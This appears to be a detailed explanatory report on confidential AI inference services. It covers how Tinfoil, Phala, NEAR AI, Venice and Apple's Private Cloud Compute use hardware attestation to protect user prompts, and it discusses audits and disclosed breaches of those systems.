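The real tree joins 128 hashes at a time, so it adds only about 0.8% to the size of the files. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, and the kernel can check any one of them by computing five hashes. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the check on, but loading normally happens only when the server starts. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and the GPU's own protections have to keep them intact.

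Checking every disk read gives a stronger guarantee than only signing the model files, because a malicious host could otherwise swap the disk's contents after the machine had checked the signature.

Outsiders can reproduce the root hash of a public model with Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), an open-source tool. It downloads a specified version of the model from Hugging Face, where most open-weight developers publish, checks the files against that site's checksums, and packs them in a fixed layout so that everyone gets the same result. In Tinfoil's tests, this took about 4 minutes for the 183-gigabyte GPT-OSS-120B and 13 minutes for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2. Outsiders cannot compute the hash of a private model, but they can see that it has not changed, which shows that they are getting the same model each time.

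### What the customer's software checks

Tinfoil provides client libraries for five programming languages, which developers build into their applications. On each connection, the library runs the usual attestation checks before sending any data. It takes its reference values from Sigstore, after checking Sigstore's signatures and confirming that the record comes from the expected repository. It checks the chipmaker's signature against a copy of the root certificate that ships with the library.

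Most of the material for these checks arrives through Tinfoil's own caching servers, but the chipmaker and Sigstore sign it, and the library checks their signatures itself. Someone controlling the caches could block the connection by withholding evidence, but could not forge any. The Rust library instead fetches the attestation directly from the TEE, according to Tinfoil's guide to running a proxy. The libraries also avoid outside attestation services such as Intel's, because these would add another party to trust.

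The library also confirms that the server's public key is the one in the report, which ties the encrypted connection to the TEE. A Tinfoil machine creates two key pairs when it starts. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation document specifications*, the first 32 bytes of the report's custom field hold a hash of the public key for TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. The next 32 bytes hold the second public key, for encrypting individual messages.

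Together they fill the 64 bytes that AMD reserves, leaving no room for a random number from the customer. An operator could therefore replay an old report. The operator would gain little, because the matching private keys exist only in the memory of the TEE that created them. A machine that still runs an old release with a known flaw is a more realistic concern, since its evidence would be genuine.

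Web browsers need the second key because a web page cannot check which TLS key a server uses. Tinfoil's *Encrypted HTTP Body Protocol* encrypts the contents of each request to the attested key. The request also carries the material the TEE uses to derive a key for the reply. Only the message headers remain readable. A company can therefore place its own server between its users and Tinfoil to handle logins and payment, and that server cannot read the prompts.

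Anyone can run an identical copy of Tinfoil's open-source software on their own machine and obtain a valid attestation for it. To stop such a copy from posing as the company's service, each TEE requests its own web certificate for a Tinfoil address and includes a hash of its attestation report in the certificate. This ties the report to a machine that could prove control of that address.

### Through the router to the model

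The customer's software connects to the model through a router, a program that chooses a machine for each request. The router also runs web searches, processes documents and counts tokens, so it has to read the prompt. Tinfoil therefore runs the router in a separate TEE, and the customer's software checks the router's attestation.

The router then verifies the next machine. It runs the same checks as the customer's software, using the Sigstore record for that model's repository, and repeats them periodically and whenever a machine's key changes. Customers can rely on these checks without running them themselves because they have already verified the router's code, which includes the checks.

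A prompt for GLM-5.3, for example, leaves the customer's computer encrypted to the router. The router decrypts it in protected memory, picks a verified GLM-5.3 machine and re-encrypts the prompt to that machine's key. vLLM computes the answer there, and the answer returns the same way. Tinfoil's billing and account servers never handle the text, and neither does the host software on either machine.

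The router uses a list that matches each model to its repository. Tinfoil builds this list into the router's program, so changing it would change the router's measurement. The company's ordinary servers supply only the addresses of available machines. If they supplied a bad address, the machine there would fail the router's check and receive nothing.

Tinfoil's conclusion that the router cannot silently substitute a different model is slightly too strong. The list fixes the repository for each model, but the router accepts the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights, and the router would admit machines running it without any change to the router's own measurement. A watchful customer could notice the new release on GitHub and in the log, but the check on connecting to the router would still pass.

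Customers can ask the router for its current list, which gives each model's repository, release, expected measurement, admitted machines and any machines that failed. The list is useful evidence because it comes from inside a TEE the customer has already verified. Each answer also identifies the machine that produced it. Checking the model machines directly is harder because they restrict incoming connections.

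### What leaves the TEE

Tinfoil has to charge for its service, so the router deliberately sends some information out of the TEE. Each billing record contains:

- the number of input, cached input and output tokens
- the model and the time
- the customer's API key, which identifies the account
- identifiers for the request, the type of request and the machine that served it

The router also sends the API key and the name of the requested model to check usage limits. None of this includes prompt or answer text. That restriction is enforced by the router's published code, which decides what goes into each message, rather than by the hardware. It therefore also depends on attestation to show that this code is running.

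The companies that carry the traffic can see the customer's internet address and the timing and size of messages. Tinfoil pads each piece of an answer so that its size does not reveal the length of the text inside. Tinfoil itself can still see the token counts, and a long prompt followed by a one-token answer probably means that the customer is classifying documents.

The optional web search feature sends search terms to an outside search company, but not the user's account or address. The chat app also runs an automated check inside the TEE for breaches of the company's usage policy. If it finds one, Tinfoil receives a flag and a conversation number attached to the user's account, but neither the text nor the type of breach. This is a small working example of reporting a broken rule without revealing the content, which a regulator might also want. Tinfoil does not apply the check to developers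 who use the inference service.

The model machine briefly keeps recent prompts in GPU memory so that it can reuse work when a customer sends the same opening text again. It never writes the prompts to disk, and customers cannot access each other's prompts.

### What the customer still has to trust

Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) lists the parties the system still depends on, starting with the chipmakers. Tinfoil acknowledges that researchers with physical access have extracted keys from AMD's SEV-SNP and forged attestations for Intel's TDX. Cloud providers host at least some of Tinfoil's machines, so customers also depend on those providers to keep the machines physically secure.

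GitHub hosts the source code and runs the build, and most customers will rely on its result without rebuilding anything. *Attestable builds* (2025), a paper from the University of Cambridge, proposes running the build inside a TEE, so that the hardware can attest which source code went in and which program came out. This avoids having to make every program reproducible. For a service like Tinfoil, it would move trust from the build host to the chipmakers, on whom the service already depends.

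Sigstore has to run an honest log. If it signed false records or showed different entries to different people, customers could accept a program that no auditor had seen.

Customers also depend on the published code being sound. In 2025 Tinfoil described its own code as a handful of files, short enough to fit in a language model's context window. But the TEE also contains a cut-down version of Ubuntu, Nvidia's drivers and vLLM, which together are far more code than a customer could review.

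Finally, the customer has to trust the software that performs the checks, and has to use it. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its libraries and signed records of how it built them. But developers can easily skip these libraries, because the service accepts OpenAI's format and an existing program can simply be pointed at Tinfoil's address. The request still goes to a TEE, but nothing verifies that before the prompt is sent, so the developer has to take the company's word for it. Other companies' apps that connect to Tinfoil have the same problem unless they run the checks themselves.

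### Beta features and past sessions

In late November 2026, Tinfoil was still introducing the third version of its attestation system, which it labelled beta. Two features that depend on it were also labelled beta. Release pinning lets a customer accept only a named release or one exact set of files, whereas the ordinary check accepts any valid release from the right repository. Freshness checks require evidence about the software and the hardware platform that is, by default, no more than seven days old. They are meant to catch machines that are outdated but still provide genuine evidence. The verification commands in Tinfoil's *CLI*, the command-line tool the company recommends to outside auditors, were also in beta.

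Checking a past session is harder. Each time a Tinfoil machine starts, public web certificate logs record a hash of its attestation report. The Sigstore log holds the expected measurements for each release. Tinfoil records this evidence for later audits but offers no supported tool for finding the entries and reconstructing the check. An auditor would also need a copy of the attestation report from somewhere else, because the certificate logs contain only its hash.

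A customer can prepare for this by saving the result of each check. The command-line tool writes a file with the time, the machine's address, the repository, the measurements, the keys and the outcome. The fields Tinfoil lists do not include the report signed by the chipmaker, so a third party would have to take the customer's word for the result. The file also describes a connection but not the prompts and answers that followed. Bicakci's proposal for grant applications would cover that gap with a signed record of each input and output. Without such a record, an inspector in December could not establish which model gave a particular answer in October.

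## Phala, NEAR AI and resellers: what an independent audit found

Tinfoil writes and runs nearly all of the software that handles a request, while other services divide the work among several companies. One company owns the machine, another supplies the software that starts and measures programs on it, a third may run a gateway that chooses a machine for each request, and a reseller may take the customer's payment. Phala and NEAR AI host models themselves and also supply them to other sellers. Both use dstack, an open-source framework for running packaged programs inside Intel TDX virtual machines.

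### How dstack measures and approves a program

A developer describes an application in a compose file, which lists the containers (packaged programs) to run and their settings. dstack then takes these steps.

1. The virtual machine starts the dstack operating system. The processor records the start-up components in three of its four measurement registers, each of which keeps a running digest like the one in the toy example.
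2. The operating system hashes the compose file and adds the hash to the fourth register. zkSecurity, a firm that audited dstack, notes that this happens before the machine creates or receives any keys.
3. The machine sends its signed report to a key server, which also runs inside a TEE.
4. The key server checks the report against lists of approved versions on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite.
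5. If both the operating system and the compose file are on the lists, the key server sends the keys that the application uses to read its stored data and secure its connections.

The lists are stored in smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that anyone can inspect. Phala's *Understanding On-Chain KMS* (key management service) describes a shared contract that lists the approved versions of the dstack operating system. Each application also has its own contract, which lists the approved compose hashes and the identities of the processors that may run them. This contract also records the address of the owner, who can change both lists.

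Tinfoil's transparency log records each version but does not control any keys. With dstack, an operator can start an unlisted version, but it gets no keys and so cannot read the application's stored data. A chat model that stores nothing loses little without them, so for inference the list is mainly useful to customers, who can compare it with the compose hash in a machine's report.

The protection depends on who controls the lists. Lit Protocol, a dstack customer, requires several of its own signers to approve changes to its application's list, but a group that Phala controls approves the operating systems, so Lit's users still depend on Phala. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes every change as needing several signatures and a waiting period. However, Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* describes both as optional, and in the simplest arrangement one administrator can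 make changes that take effect immediately. A customer who reads that a service has "on-chain" governance still needs to find out which arrangement it uses.

### The June 2026 breach at Phala

Phala also offers an off-chain version, which can run a new configuration without first recording it on a blockchain. An attack on 31 May and 1 June 2026 showed the difference between the two versions.

Phala lets customers attach a pre-launch script, a program that runs with full privileges before the containers start and can read the application's decrypted secrets. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a few of its web endpoints let anyone who knew a machine's identifier modify it, even if they didn't own it. An attacker replaced the scripts on roughly 100 machines with one that copied each machine's secrets to an outside server. Saving a new script restarts the machine, so the malicious script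 ran immediately.

An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty endpoint, and neither Phala's tests nor its reviewers caught the missing ownership check. The attacker sent only three to five requests a minute to stay under simple rate limits. A customer noticed the problem after about a day, before Phala's monitoring detected it. Phala fixed the fault an hour later, and its test suite now rejects any endpoint that skips the check.

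The TEE hardware worked as designed throughout. The pre-launch script is part of the measured compose file, so each altered machine would have reported a new hash. A customer could have spotted the change by comparing the new hash with a pinned copy of the old one, but not by checking only for a genuine Intel TEE. Machines that used the on-chain version were not affected. According to Phala's *addComposeHash*, Phala rejects a changed script on those machines until someone registers the new hash on the blockchain, which requires the owner's key.

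### Why each hop needs its own check

RedPill sells many models through one address and forwards each request to the company that hosts the model. In May 2026, Phala, NEAR AI and Chutes each hosted some of its models. Chutes combines Intel TDX with Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, and its *Private AI Inference* also lists measured start-up, an encrypted system disk and a rule that admits only signed container images.

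Venice offers several levels of privacy, including a private tier that relies mostly on a promise not to keep logs and an encrypted tier that uses TEEs at Phala and NEAR AI. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, traced a request through the encrypted tier in August 2026. He has a stake in this tier because he wrote a program that connects other software to it, but his findings are mostly unflattering.

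1. A program on the customer's computer encrypts the prompt to a key from a TDX report.
2. Venice checks the account and counts usage, but sees only the encrypted text.
3. A gateway, inside a TEE that Phala operates, decrypts the prompt.
4. The gateway checks the report from the next machine, a router, and opens a connection to the key in that report.
5. The router passes the prompt to a machine with GPUs.

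As with Tinfoil's router, the customer checks only the gateway's report and relies on the gateway's code to verify the next machine. Bednar found that, on Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of that verification but continued even when it failed. An unprotected server could therefore receive prompts from a properly attested gateway, and the customer's check would still pass.

Billing, routing and resale are all reasons to put another computer between the customer and the model. Between July and November 2026, Dragos, an industrial security company, sent nearly two million prompts containing planted passwords and keys through the wider market to see what happened to them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging tools. Some prompts sent to American providers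 reached Chinese AI organisations, and thieves used stolen keys for tens of thousands of requests. The test did not target TEE services, but it shows that the machines behind a reseller's address can be a serious weakness.

Venice's encrypted tier also cannot carry the structured instructions that AI agents use to call other programs, so Bednar's software has to guess them from the model's plain text. He found that agents work for a few exchanges and then break.

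### A registry that tests the evidence daily

The security researcher Andrew Miller runs *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests confidential-inference services. Every day at 13:17 UTC, a script requests each provider's attestation evidence, checks it and publishes the results. Anyone can run the same code. According to Bednar, the registry covered roughly twenty providers by August 2026.

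The results appear in a table with one row for each model and eight columns. Seven of the columns record these checks:

- The report contains the random number that the script sent.
- Intel's signature on the report is valid.
- The report contains a hash of the server's public key.
- Nvidia's attestation covers the GPU.
- The public key matches the address that the provider gives for it.
- The report commits to the hash of the compose file.
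- The machine behind the gateway, if there is one, also has valid evidence.

The eighth column shows whether the service passed every check its design requires. On 13 May 2026, only one of the 22 rows passed. Some failures had little to do with security. NEAR AI no longer served two of the models, and two requests to Venice timed out. Every check for Tinfoil was blank or an error, perhaps partly because the table is designed around Intel's reports and the Tinfoil machines in it use AMD's.

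The script cannot determine who may change the software, whether the operator has another way into the system, or whether outsiders can rebuild the program from its source. Miller therefore adds a verdict based on a written checklist that covers these points. A service reaches Stage 1 if it passes every essential item and otherwise stays at Stage 0. For these verdicts, Miller assumes that customers use a client program that checks every link and refuses to connect if any check fails.

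| Service | Automated result, 13 May 2026 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Four models passed six checks and failed the one for the machine behind the gateway | Stage 1 with a strict client | Every newly approved compose hash appears on a public blockchain |
| Tinfoil | No checks passed | Stage 1 | A manual review found that no setting under the operator's control affects the prompt's path |
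| Venice | One model passed overall, three gave no evidence | Stage 0 to 1 for the machines, Stage 0 for its instructions to AI agents | Security depends on which company hosts each model |
| RedPill on Phala's machines | Two models passed five checks | Stage 0 | The operator can install a login |
| RedPill on Chutes | Two models passed three checks | Stage 0 | No GPU evidence and no compose hash |

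The automated results alone would have misled a buyer, because they were almost the opposite of the verdicts. The only model that passed overall belonged to Venice, which did not receive a clear Stage 1, while NEAR AI and Tinfoil reached Stage 1 even though none of their models passed overall.

Venice received a lower verdict because of its published "skills", the instructions that AI agents follow when they connect to a service. The skills misnamed the encryption protocol, linked to a missing page and left out the standard checks. An agent that followed them would trust whichever key it received first. Programs that do their own checking do not use these instructions.

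### Faults behind the passing checks

RedPill's models on Phala's machines ran on a development version of the dstack operating system, which included a remote-login program and debugging tools. The pre-launch script copied any login key the operator supplied into the administrator's account. With that key, the operator could read prompts even though the machine's attestation was valid. The measurement covered the script, but customers could not tell from it whether anyone had supplied a key, and no other check on their side could rule out this access. Phala could have prevented it by switching to the production version, which disables logins, but had not done so by early May.

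Phala's verification software had a different fault. When Nvidia's or Intel's online service checks an attestation, it returns the result in a signed token. Phala's software read these tokens without checking their signatures, so anyone able to alter a token on its way to the customer could have forged a pass. Miller acknowledges that the registry inherits this fault, so some of its own passing results deserve less confidence.

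On 5 May 2026, a client asked NEAR AI for DeepSeek-V3.1 and received answers from Qwen3.5-122B, a different company's model. The client noticed because it compared the model names in the request and the response. The other checks could not reveal the swap, because a genuine TEE was running an approved program. The swap may have been innocent. NEAR AI may have redirected a retired model's name to a newer model, since its error messages mention model aliases. Even so, a customer who did not compare the names would have received a different model with no warning. Comparing names works only if the reported name is accurate, whereas Tinfoil's method checks the weights themselves.

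In March and April 2026, before the audit, NEAR AI removed an address that its gateway used to find its model machines and that the operator could rewrite. It also made the gateway check each machine's evidence before sending it a request. But the gateway still had no list of approved compose hashes, so it would accept any up-to-date Intel TEE, whatever program it ran. The blockchain record that should have identified the key server was also empty. The strict client makes up for both gaps because it keeps its own list of approved programs and keys, and rejects anything new until its maintainers have reviewed it. NEAR AI's Stage 1 verdict therefore depends heavily on that client, and a customer who connects with ordinary software gets less protection.

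Miller tested Chutes only through RedPill. Chutes offers its evidence directly, but customers have to request it separately for each model, with an access key and a fresh random number. In *Private inference*, Chutes tells writers of product pages not to claim that attestation passed unless someone has fully checked Intel's signature, a rule that several competitors' marketing would break.

### What changed after May

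Phala has since redesigned its service to address some of these gaps. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, as of November 2026 every answer comes with a signed receipt that contains a hash of the response and points to evidence about the machine that produced it. The service uses the same format for models hosted by Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Fortanix, Chutes and others. If the receipts work as described, they give a customer a record of a single answer, which the file saved by Tinfoil's command-line tool does not. They would also let an auditor follow a request beyond the gateway.

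Phala also advertises that the host has no administrator access, but Bednar's August audit had found otherwise on Venice's route. The Phala-operated gateway still ran a development version of dstack, and the operator might have installed a login key without the attestation showing it. The gateway assembled its program at start-up from a stored cache, so the measurement did not identify exactly which code ran. Its settings also allowed public logs that could expose fragments of failed requests. Phala's description is newer than these findings, but it is the company's own account.

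Both companies then disclosed breaches. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the model-serving program, on one of NEAR AI's servers. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests during processing, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users and reached 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEEs. NEAR AI said that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment." An attestation check would probably have passed during the attack. NEAR AI patched the flaw on all its inference servers and promised to examine the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

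Phala's second breach involved DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a model it served to customers of OpenRouter, which resells access to hundreds of models. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that an attacker compromised a server handling those requests on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November, and took credentials from the affected virtual machines. Phala's product listing, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, advertises the model as running in a GPU TEE, with receipts and attestation. The published reports do not show whether the attacker got inside the protected machine or some requests went to a server outside it.

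OpenRouter removed three providers after the Dragos test. ENTER.CO names Phala as one of them, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos identified the three. Either way, Phala has disclosed the breach.

### Who should check the evidence

In most confidential-computing services, the company that runs the machines also checks their attestation. NEAR AI (2026) describes this as a gap between a security property and a security promise, particularly for customers with legal duties to protect data. In August 2026, NEAR AI began sending its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which checks the signature and firmware against Intel's reference values and returns a signed token. Intel runs this service inside its own TEEs and can produce evidence that the service was unmodified when it issued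 a token.

Other software can act on such a token without processing the attestation evidence itself. A key server can refuse to release a key without one, and an auditor can keep it as third-party evidence. This helps a bank or hospital that lacks the staff to interpret hardware measurements and doesn't want to do so.

An operator may still be able to read an environment that has been shown to be intact, contrary to what NEAR AI argues. RedPill's models on Phala's machines ran in genuine Intel TEEs, but their software allowed an operator to log in. A token covering only the processor and its firmware would have been accurate without revealing this access. Nor would it have revealed NEAR AI's November breach or the physical tampering that researchers have used to defeat dstack in a laboratory.

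A verifier can also check the software, but someone has to decide which software to accept. SCRT Labs, the company behind SecretVM, enabled Intel Trust Authority on all its machines in May 2026. According to the Secret Network Foundation, each machine comes with SCRT Labs' own Intel credentials and a policy written by the Secret project. Intel signs the result, but by default the seller decides what counts as a pass. Operators can add their own policies and receive a separate token for each, so an auditor could apply stricter rules than the seller's.

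Targon, a cloud service from Manifold Labs, shows how much control a platform can keep when it runs on machines owned by anonymous hosts. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Manifold Labs and Intel, describes its checks. Each host receives a virtual machine with an encrypted disk, and the key is available only after attestation. About every 72 minutes, independent validators send the machine a new random number and collect a fresh report. The CPU signs data that includes the GPU's report, which ties the two together.

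But the validators have no access to Intel's service, so they send the evidence to Targon's own key server. That server passes it to Intel and compares the measurements with Targon's expected values, and Targon alone decides whether the machine may take work. This arrangement can protect Targon from dishonest hosts, which is its main purpose, but it gives customers less protection against Targon itself. A regulator that relied on the same arrangement would be trusting the platform to apply the rules to its own suppliers.

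Phala argues that customers should verify the evidence themselves. Its client software, like Tinfoil's libraries, checks the chipmaker's signature on the customer's computer, so "Phala is not asked to vouch for itself". The check can also run in a web page or in a small program, like Bednar's, that sits between an existing application and the service.

Checking Intel's signature is easier than confirming which program is running. Phala's software can confirm the program only if the customer has supplied a list of acceptable compose hashes, and the customer needs a reason to trust each hash. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, starts from the public contract and works down to the individual program. Like the Cambridge proposal for attestable builds, it recommends building programs inside a TEE when a reproducible build is too difficult. Few customers will do this for every update.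 Phala's simplest example, a one-line request from a standard command-line tool, returns a receipt number without checking anything.

The two approaches are compatible, and NEAR AI still publishes its raw evidence alongside Intel's token. A customer could leave the hardware check to Intel and keep their own list of approved programs. That list deserves more attention than the choice of hardware verifier, because most of the faults Miller and Bednar found were in the software. The maintainers of a few client programs will probably keep such lists for everyone else, as the maintainers of the strict client already do for NEAR AI.

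## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that are too demanding for the user's device. Before sending a request, the device checks the server's attestation and confirms that a public transparency log lists the server's software. Apple's phones and computers do this automatically, whereas few customers of NEAR AI or Phala will ever compare a compose hash themselves. PCC has hundreds of millions of users, according to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026).

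Many of those users may not know when they are using it. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's software on Macs and an iPhone and found that proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, while summarising a text or suggesting a reply to an email ran in the cloud. The device does not show where a request is processed, and no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models.

Until 2026, every PCC server used Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google's machines.

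### Five requirements

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the security team's post on the move, keeps the five requirements that the company set in 2024.

- Stateless computation: a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the protections have to be technical, because a company can break or change a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: nobody, including Apple's own engineers, has a special way into a running server. Apple left out remote logins and debugging tools altogether, in a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes.
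- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one user and has to compromise the whole fleet instead.
- Verifiable transparency: outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it.

The first requirement depends on the last because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a prompt. Only the server's software can do that, so the user needs evidence about that software.

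### The original design on Apple's chips

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes end-to-end encryption as the company's strongest defence for sensitive data, but a model has to read its prompts unencrypted. In 2024, Apple responded by bringing the security design of its phones to its servers, with custom chips and a hardened operating system.

1. The device identifies itself once to an Apple identity service, which issues a long-lived token showing that the device may use PCC.
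2. The device exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens.
3. It checks the attestation of the servers it may use and encrypts the request so that only they can read it.
4. It sends the request, with a one-time token attached, through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the device's internet address but not the contents.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token without learning the address.
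6. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

Apple issues both kinds of token with blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing the token's number. In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it to recover the number.

Suppose the device picks 5 as its token number and 2 as a random number. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends Apple the remainder, 7. Apple computes 7⁷ = 823,543, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The device divides 28 by its random number, 2, to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the device later presents 5 and 14, Apple cannot match them to the 7 and 28 it saw earlier, because other tokens combined with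 other random numbers would also have produced 7.

None of the services in the earlier sections hides the customer's identity this thoroughly. Tinfoil's billing records, for example, include the API key that identifies the account. Apple does not need such records because the service is free to owners of its devices, and it only has to limit how much each device uses.

### What runs on Google's machines

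Apple began using Google's servers with a new generation of its models, built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. It uses those servers for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests in which the model operates other programs. Apple's older models had fallen behind. Dittmar and colleagues gave the PCC model a standard test of general knowledge between December 2025 and early March 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's published score was 16.7% to 22.8% higher than the PCC model's scores. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, and the companies have not disclosed the regions, capacity or price involved.

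Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs run the models in confidential-computing mode, and Intel CPUs with TDX run the confidential virtual machines that feed them. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the third part, Titan, a security chip that Google designs and installs across its fleet. Titan gives evidence that the physical machine started with the right software.

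Apple counts everything from the firmware and the host operating system to the application as software that users have to trust, and it applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to all of it. Ordinary confidential computing treats the host as hostile and then largely ignores it, because encryption is supposed to make the host's software irrelevant. But that software can still attack a confidential virtual machine through side channels. Apple and Google therefore wrote an open-source host system that outsiders can inspect. Measuring the host does not remove the side channels, but it makes it much harder for anyone to install a program that exploits them.

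### Two roots of trust

Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Every service described so far depends on each chipmaker separately, so if someone stole the keys that certify Intel's chips, a fake machine could pass every check that relies on Intel. With two roots, the attacker would also have to forge evidence from a second company.

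Flaws in Intel's TDX firmware could have let someone who controlled the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory, according to an 11 August 2026 bulletin in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. They affected every Google confidential virtual machine that used TDX, which Apple also relies on when it uses Google's servers. Google had already updated its servers when it published the bulletin, but until then Intel's evidence alone would have been weak protection against a malicious host.

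The benefit depends on the two roots failing independently. If, for illustration, each had a 1 in 50 chance of a serious break in a given year and the breaks were unrelated, both would fail in the same year once in 2,500 years on average. If one party can break both, the second root adds almost no protection.

Apple does not name the pairs it uses, but Intel and Titan are the obvious candidates for the CPU. Titan is a real second obstacle to a thief who has stolen Intel's keys, but a much weaker one to Google, which designs Titan, owns the machines and keeps them in its own buildings. If Google were the attacker, users would depend mainly on Intel and Nvidia. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), an industry body's account of a conference that June, describes Apple's aim as minimising trust even in the hardware supplier. Some trust in Google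 remains, because it supplies part of the evidence about its own machines.

### The hardware ledger and the key machine

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. An attestation report shows that a chip is genuine, but a genuine chip could be in an attacker's laboratory. Allen and colleagues warned that a fake TEE could join a service's pool. The ledger addresses this risk because a machine that never went through Apple's process has no entry, and nobody can add a machine and later remove its entry.

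Apple's post does not specify whether phones check the ledger themselves or whether outsiders can read it. If only Apple can read it, the ledger protects Apple from its suppliers and gives users one more reason to trust Apple. The ledger also cannot show what happens to a listed machine after it enters the building.

Apple also keeps the private keys that match the attested public keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that is not exposed to outside input. The software that reads users' requests and runs the model is the part most likely to contain an exploitable flaw, because it is large and has to process whatever people send it. An attacker who took over that software could read requests passing through at the time, but could not simply copy the private keys and use them elsewhere.

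This arrangement should contain attacks like the November 2026 breach of NEAR AI, which exploited a flaw in its model-serving software. Apple also limits the damage by using a separate process for the first reading of network data from each request, and by restarting the shared inference software at short intervals so that an intruder cannot stay for long.

### Apple alone approves the software

Apple devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has signed. Google owns the machines but cannot receive users' data by running its own software on them.

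A regulator that wanted to control which software runs on someone else's chips would be in a similar position to Apple. Apple's arrangement works because the phone can withhold the data and because Google is a willing partner under contract. A regulator would need something of comparable value to withhold, and the operator might not want to cooperate.

### What Apple has deployed and published, and what outsiders have found

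In June 2026 NVIDIA reported that Apple was already using NVIDIA GPUs for PCC on Google Cloud. But Apple said the service would move towards "the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, so early users did not yet have all the protections described above. Apple did not say which were missing.

Apple has promised to publish every program that PCC runs on Google's servers, along with research tools, an updated security guide and access to live servers in a research mode. Its engineers gave more technical detail at the June conference, and the company scheduled the guide and the research programme for later in the year. A November paper on PCC, discussed below, still cites only the June post for the Google version. Outside researchers' main findings so far concern the version on Apple's chips.

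Researchers have had more material to examine there. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced in October 2024 that anyone could run the server software on a Mac in a Virtual Research Environment. Apple also published the programs and the source code of key parts, though it can publish some programs up to 90 days after release. Apple's builds are not reproducible, so researchers cannot confirm that the source code matches what the servers run.

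Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's live service did not always match its published source code and documentation. They altered the tokens stored on their own devices and watched how the service responded. The source code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but the service accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. They also swapped tokens between two Macs without causing an error, although the documentation describes a check that should have caught this. One-time tokens worked between two and five times.

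These faults mainly affect Apple's ability to prevent abuse of a free service, and none of them exposed a prompt. One finding does affect privacy, because each one-time token comes with an extra value that can link it to the device's long-lived token. Someone with all three could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple passes all three only to the server that handles the request, so an attacker would first have to compromise a server. The team reported everything to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

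Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, found a more serious flaw in the program that prepares a server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an attacker who controlled the server's start-up configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's operational records to another machine. The records included data linked to the AI requests the server was handling, according to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026). Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000.

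He found the flaw in the research environment, which is a good argument for publishing server software. The published source code also contained an empty function where a check could have stopped the attack, but it took a paid specialist to notice.

Apple (2026) has also published an SOC 3 report, an audit of whether a company's controls work as it claims. The audit examined the system that prepares PCC servers and covered May 2025 to April 2026, before the announcement about Google.

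### Google's and Meta's consumer systems

Google's own service for sending heavy requests from personal devices to the cloud is Private AI Compute. It runs Gemini models on Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that Google designs, so Google supplies the software, the AI chips and the data centres. The CPU side still depends on AMD, since Google's November 2025 technical brief describes an AMD-based TEE that encrypts memory and isolates it from the host. Outsiders could inspect little of the first version in November 2025, when Google relied on a paid auditor and left deeper independent checks for later. The auditor's report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), carries the standard warning that such work does not guarantee a system's security. By September 2026 Google had added a tamper-proof public record of its server software, according to Help Net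 Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

Google also plans to drop the rule that its servers keep nothing. An assistant that forgets everything after each task is less useful, so Google intends to store users' context in encrypted databases, with the keys only on users' devices. A protected server would decrypt the context for each request, update it and encrypt it again. An attacker who stole the database couldn't read it without the keys, but a flaw in the server software could expose months of a person's history instead of one prompt.

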